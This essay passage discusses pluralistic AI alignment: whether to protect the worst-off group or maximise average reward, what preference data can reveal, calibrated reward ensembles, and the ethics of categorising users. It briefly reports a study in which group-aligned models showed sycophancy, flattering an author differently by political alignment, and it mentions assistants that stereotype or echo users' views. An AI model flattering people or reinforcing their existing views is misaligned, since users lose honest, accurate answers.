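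One way to avoid drawing a line is to consider only the worst-off individual. In the example above, the policy would then be halfway between the two most extreme people, who would in effect decide for everyone. Rawls did not intend his principle to work like this, but Tungodden and Vallentyne show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose three people receive benefits of 1, 10 and 10 under one arrangement, and 2, 9 and 9 under another. A principle that counts everyone's benefits up to a fixed level of 10 ranks the first arrangement higher. But if the least advantaged are defined relative to others, such as everyone below the average, then under mild conditions a principle that gives them priority can never rank an arrangement higher if it leaves the worst-off person with less.

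Rawls's reasons also apply better to some minorities than to others. The main one is reciprocity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. People who are better off should not gain at the expense of the less advantaged, who would otherwise come to feel that society neglects them. This argument is most convincing for people who lose repeatedly. Suppose there are ten issues, and the most cautious tenth of people loses on each. If the issues are unrelated, fewer than one person in 500 will lose on five or more. If the same type of person is the most cautious on every issue, a tenth of the population will lose on all ten. A single dimension behind all ten issues would also produce regular losers, so a minority's claim to protection depends more on how closely the issues are linked than on whether people fall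 into separate groups.

If an assistant can give different users different answers, its developers don't need to choose one way of dividing people. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) allows groups to overlap, so the nurse could count as a Catholic, a health worker and a woman at once. Its algorithm learns from one comparison per user and guarantees every named group an average benefit within a fixed factor of what the best single policy for that group would provide. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the best single policy for the worst-served group would have given it 8% more average benefit than the algorithm did, compared with 28% more than a standard method that ignored groups.

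The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the model is free to give it, the loss approaches zero. A group that resembles a type therefore gets more protection than an equally large slice of a continuum. But developers have to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. A minority they haven't named gets no guarantee of its own.

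### What it takes to find the average

Minimising the average loss avoids the problem of where to cut, but it requires information that preference data often lack. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) studies a single policy for users of several types, each with its own reward function. It proves that, under weak assumptions, only a weighted average of the types' rewards gives a definite answer from choices alone. Choices reveal the differences between a type's rewards but not their absolute level. In the invented example below, adding 3 to all of type B's rewards changes none of B's choices.

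| | Type A | Type B | Lower of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Answer Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer X, with 3 added for B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer Y, with 3 added for B | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

The worst-off-group rule picks Y the first time and X the second, although the choices are the same, while the average favours X both times. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore needs some other way to compare how well off the groups are. The squared-distance example made this comparison by assuming that no one loses anything when the policy matches their view.

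Shirali and colleagues also prove that developers can't learn the average from anonymous choices. Suppose 55% of choices favour answer X. Perhaps everyone picks X 55% of the time, in which case X leads by 0.20 points in average reward. Or perhaps 60% of people pick it nine times in ten, and the other 40% pick it only once in forty. The total is still 55%, but Y now leads by 0.15 because the minority's preference is so much stronger. (This treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences, as the Bradley–Terry model does.)

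Standard training ranks responses by how often they win, as in a Borda count, so it can favour an answer that few people really want. In one of the paper's examples, three types of user are equally common. The first gives long, medium and short summaries rewards of 4, 1 and 0. The second reverses these rewards, and the third gives 1 to medium summaries and 0 to the others. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, while medium ones average 1. Yet standard training ranks medium summaries first, because they win about 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others. The ranking can also depend on how often each alternative appears in the comparisons. This could change the rankings for 306 of the 1,519 Pew survey questions that the team analysed.

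Linking pairs of choices made by the same person helps here too. If everyone picks X 55% of the time, a randomly chosen person picks it twice in a row 30% of the time, compared with 49% in the divided population. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much people differ and so partly correct the training.

A full correction is possible if someone from every type judges every comparison. Suppose there are two types, one that picks the protective answer 90% of the time and one that picks it 20% of the time. They agree on the protective answer in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases and on the other answer in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The odds among these agreements are 18 to 8, or 2.25, which is the product of the two types' own odds, 9 and 1/4. Half the logarithm of these odds is therefore the average reward difference. But the method discards the 74% of cases in which the types disagree. The team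 proves that with more than three types, any method that trains the model directly on the choices and reliably finds the best policy must also discard disagreements. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results avoids this waste but takes more resources.

The average reward doesn't depend on whether people fall into types, since every person could be a type of their own, but the method for finding it does, because it assumes that one member can represent the whole type. If the types are only slices of a continuum, each slice mixes strong and weak preferences, and the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

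An and Du connect this work to an old dispute between utilitarians, who favour the average, and followers of Rawls. The proof shows what can be learned from people's choices, but it doesn't settle that dispute. Shirali and colleagues themselves call the rule for combining preferences a social and policy question, and they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

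### Keeping the disagreement without the groups

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) reproduce disagreement without assigning anyone to a group. They train a small set of reward functions whose weights add up to one. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two responses, the total weight of the reward functions that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. Developers need to know how many annotators chose each response, but not which annotators chose it.

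Suppose that 60% of people prefer a cautious answer about assisted death and 30% prefer a cautious answer about experiments on embryos. Both sets of reward functions below are perfectly calibrated.

| Where the reward function prefers caution | Weight in set 1 | Weight in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On both questions | 30% | 0% |
| On assisted death only | 30% | 60% |
| On embryos only | 0% | 30% |
| On neither | 40% | 10% |

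Set 1 could come from people spread along a single scale of caution. In set 2, most people are cautious about one question and not the other, as if they judged by different features of a case. The shares alone can't show which set is right, and Halpern and colleagues do not try to recover the true groups. Their method therefore works whether people fall into types or vary along dimensions, but the reward functions it produces are not evidence of types.

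A few reward functions are enough for a rough match, for the same reason that a small poll gives a rough estimate. If developers could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error for any pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, that limit is 0.01, which means a typical error of at most 10 percentage points.

In practice, the team trains the reward functions one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, two to four reward functions matched the split between annotators better than any single reward function that always sides with the majority. That baseline is easy to beat, because if 63% of people prefer a response, it in effect predicts 100% and is off by 37 points, whereas an ordinary reward model that predicted 63% would be right. But a system that always gives the highest-scoring answer would still ignore the other 37%,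 and several reward functions can avoid that.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove extreme reward functions with only a limited loss of calibration. They call a reward function extreme if it disagrees with randomly chosen annotators much more often than the best possible one would. Removing these functions could keep out dangerous views, but the definition covers only how unusual a view is, so developers could also remove the views of a small, peaceful religious minority that disagreed with most people on most questions.

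### What each form of pluralism needs to know

An *Overton-pluralistic* system, which presents all the reasonable positions, needs to know which positions people hold but not who holds them. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring both coverage and validity. If people hold four positions and a model lists five, of which three match, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Both measures require developers to count positions. On assisted death, people may set the limit at a life expectancy of one month, six months or two years, or set no limit, and someone has to decide how many positions that makes. So even a system that never classifies people may have to divide a continuum of opinions into separate positions.

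Developers of a *steerable* system need to know what follows from the perspective it is asked to take. If the perspective is a value, they have to work out what that value implies. If it is a group, they need data on the group's members, including how much they disagree. For this reason, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, train a model on the distribution of beliefs within a group. Wu and Bodhwani add that telling a model to take a group's perspective should bring its answers closer to what members really think, and should change them little on questions where groups agree; a model that invents differences on those questions is stereotyping.

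Aligning a model with a group's opinions can also have side effects. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether this changes how much the model flatters people. One model aligned with Democrats judged an author more critically than its Republican-aligned counterpart did, but affirmed him more warmly.

A *distributional* system needs the share of a population that gives each answer, but it doesn't need types. Its predictions can match the population well overall and still leave out a minority. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70% of people choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only 10% of the probability, but it leaves out a view held by one person in ten.

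Pairwise choices may not show what share of people favours each answer, which such a system needs to know. Suppose an assistant can give a permissive, a balanced or a strict answer. In one population, half the people rank them in that order and half in the reverse order, so the balanced answer is nobody's favourite. In another, half rank them balanced, strict, permissive and half rank them permissive, strict, balanced, so the balanced answer is the favourite of half the people. In both populations, every comparison between two answers splits 50–50. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore estimate the range of shares that would fit the comparisons. They then choose a policy that gives each group's favourite answer a probability of at least some fraction of the group's share. Asking people directly for their favourite would remove the ambiguity in this example.

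### Should an assistant put people in categories?

One moral objection to types is that they treat a person as an example of a category. If the assistant tells the nurse what Catholics usually think, it bases its answer on other people's opinions. Sorensen and colleagues warn in their roadmap that broad attributes can "flatten" the people they describe. Continuous scales only partly avoid this problem, since predictions about her still draw on people with similar scores. But her own answers can change her score by any amount, whereas they change her label only if she crosses a boundary.

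Labels may also harden divisions. In an invented example, 41% of a group disagrees with its majority, and an assistant always gives members the majority's view. If this persuades one in ten of the remaining dissenters each year, dissent falls to 24% after five years. In new data, the label would then look more accurate than it was at the start. The example leaves out people who would surely react against the advice. Personal scales carry a related risk, because an assistant that always reflects the nurse's own views back to her may make her less likely to reconsider them. Halpern and colleagues cite the risk of such echo chambers as one reason to keep the number of reward functions small.

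Members of a group, however, can act together to challenge how an AI represents them. The members of a church can compare the answers they receive, commission a survey, choose a representative and complain that the assistant misstates their beliefs. A pattern of bad answers across a thousand members of a named group is harder to dismiss as an accident than a single bad answer. People who share the weights 0.90 and 0.49 in a preference model don't know that they have anything in common.

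This argument is strong for groups that people recognise but weak for clusters that an algorithm has found, because people can't organise as "group 5 of 8" without knowing who else is in it. Recognised groups don't have to be types in the statistical sense. American Catholics disagree about assisted death but can still ask to be heard as a group, though their disagreement raises the question of whether their bishops speak for them. Developers could therefore store the nurse's views as numbers and still check how well the assistant serves Catholics as a group.

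Some identities are chosen. If the nurse has converted to Catholicism, she may want advice based on its teaching even when her everyday choices fall short of it. A system that learned only from those choices would treat her lapses as her real preferences and advise her accordingly. Here the label expresses a commitment, and ignoring it would also fail to treat her as an individual. But this argument applies only to labels that people choose for themselves and can give up, not to ones that a developer infers without asking.
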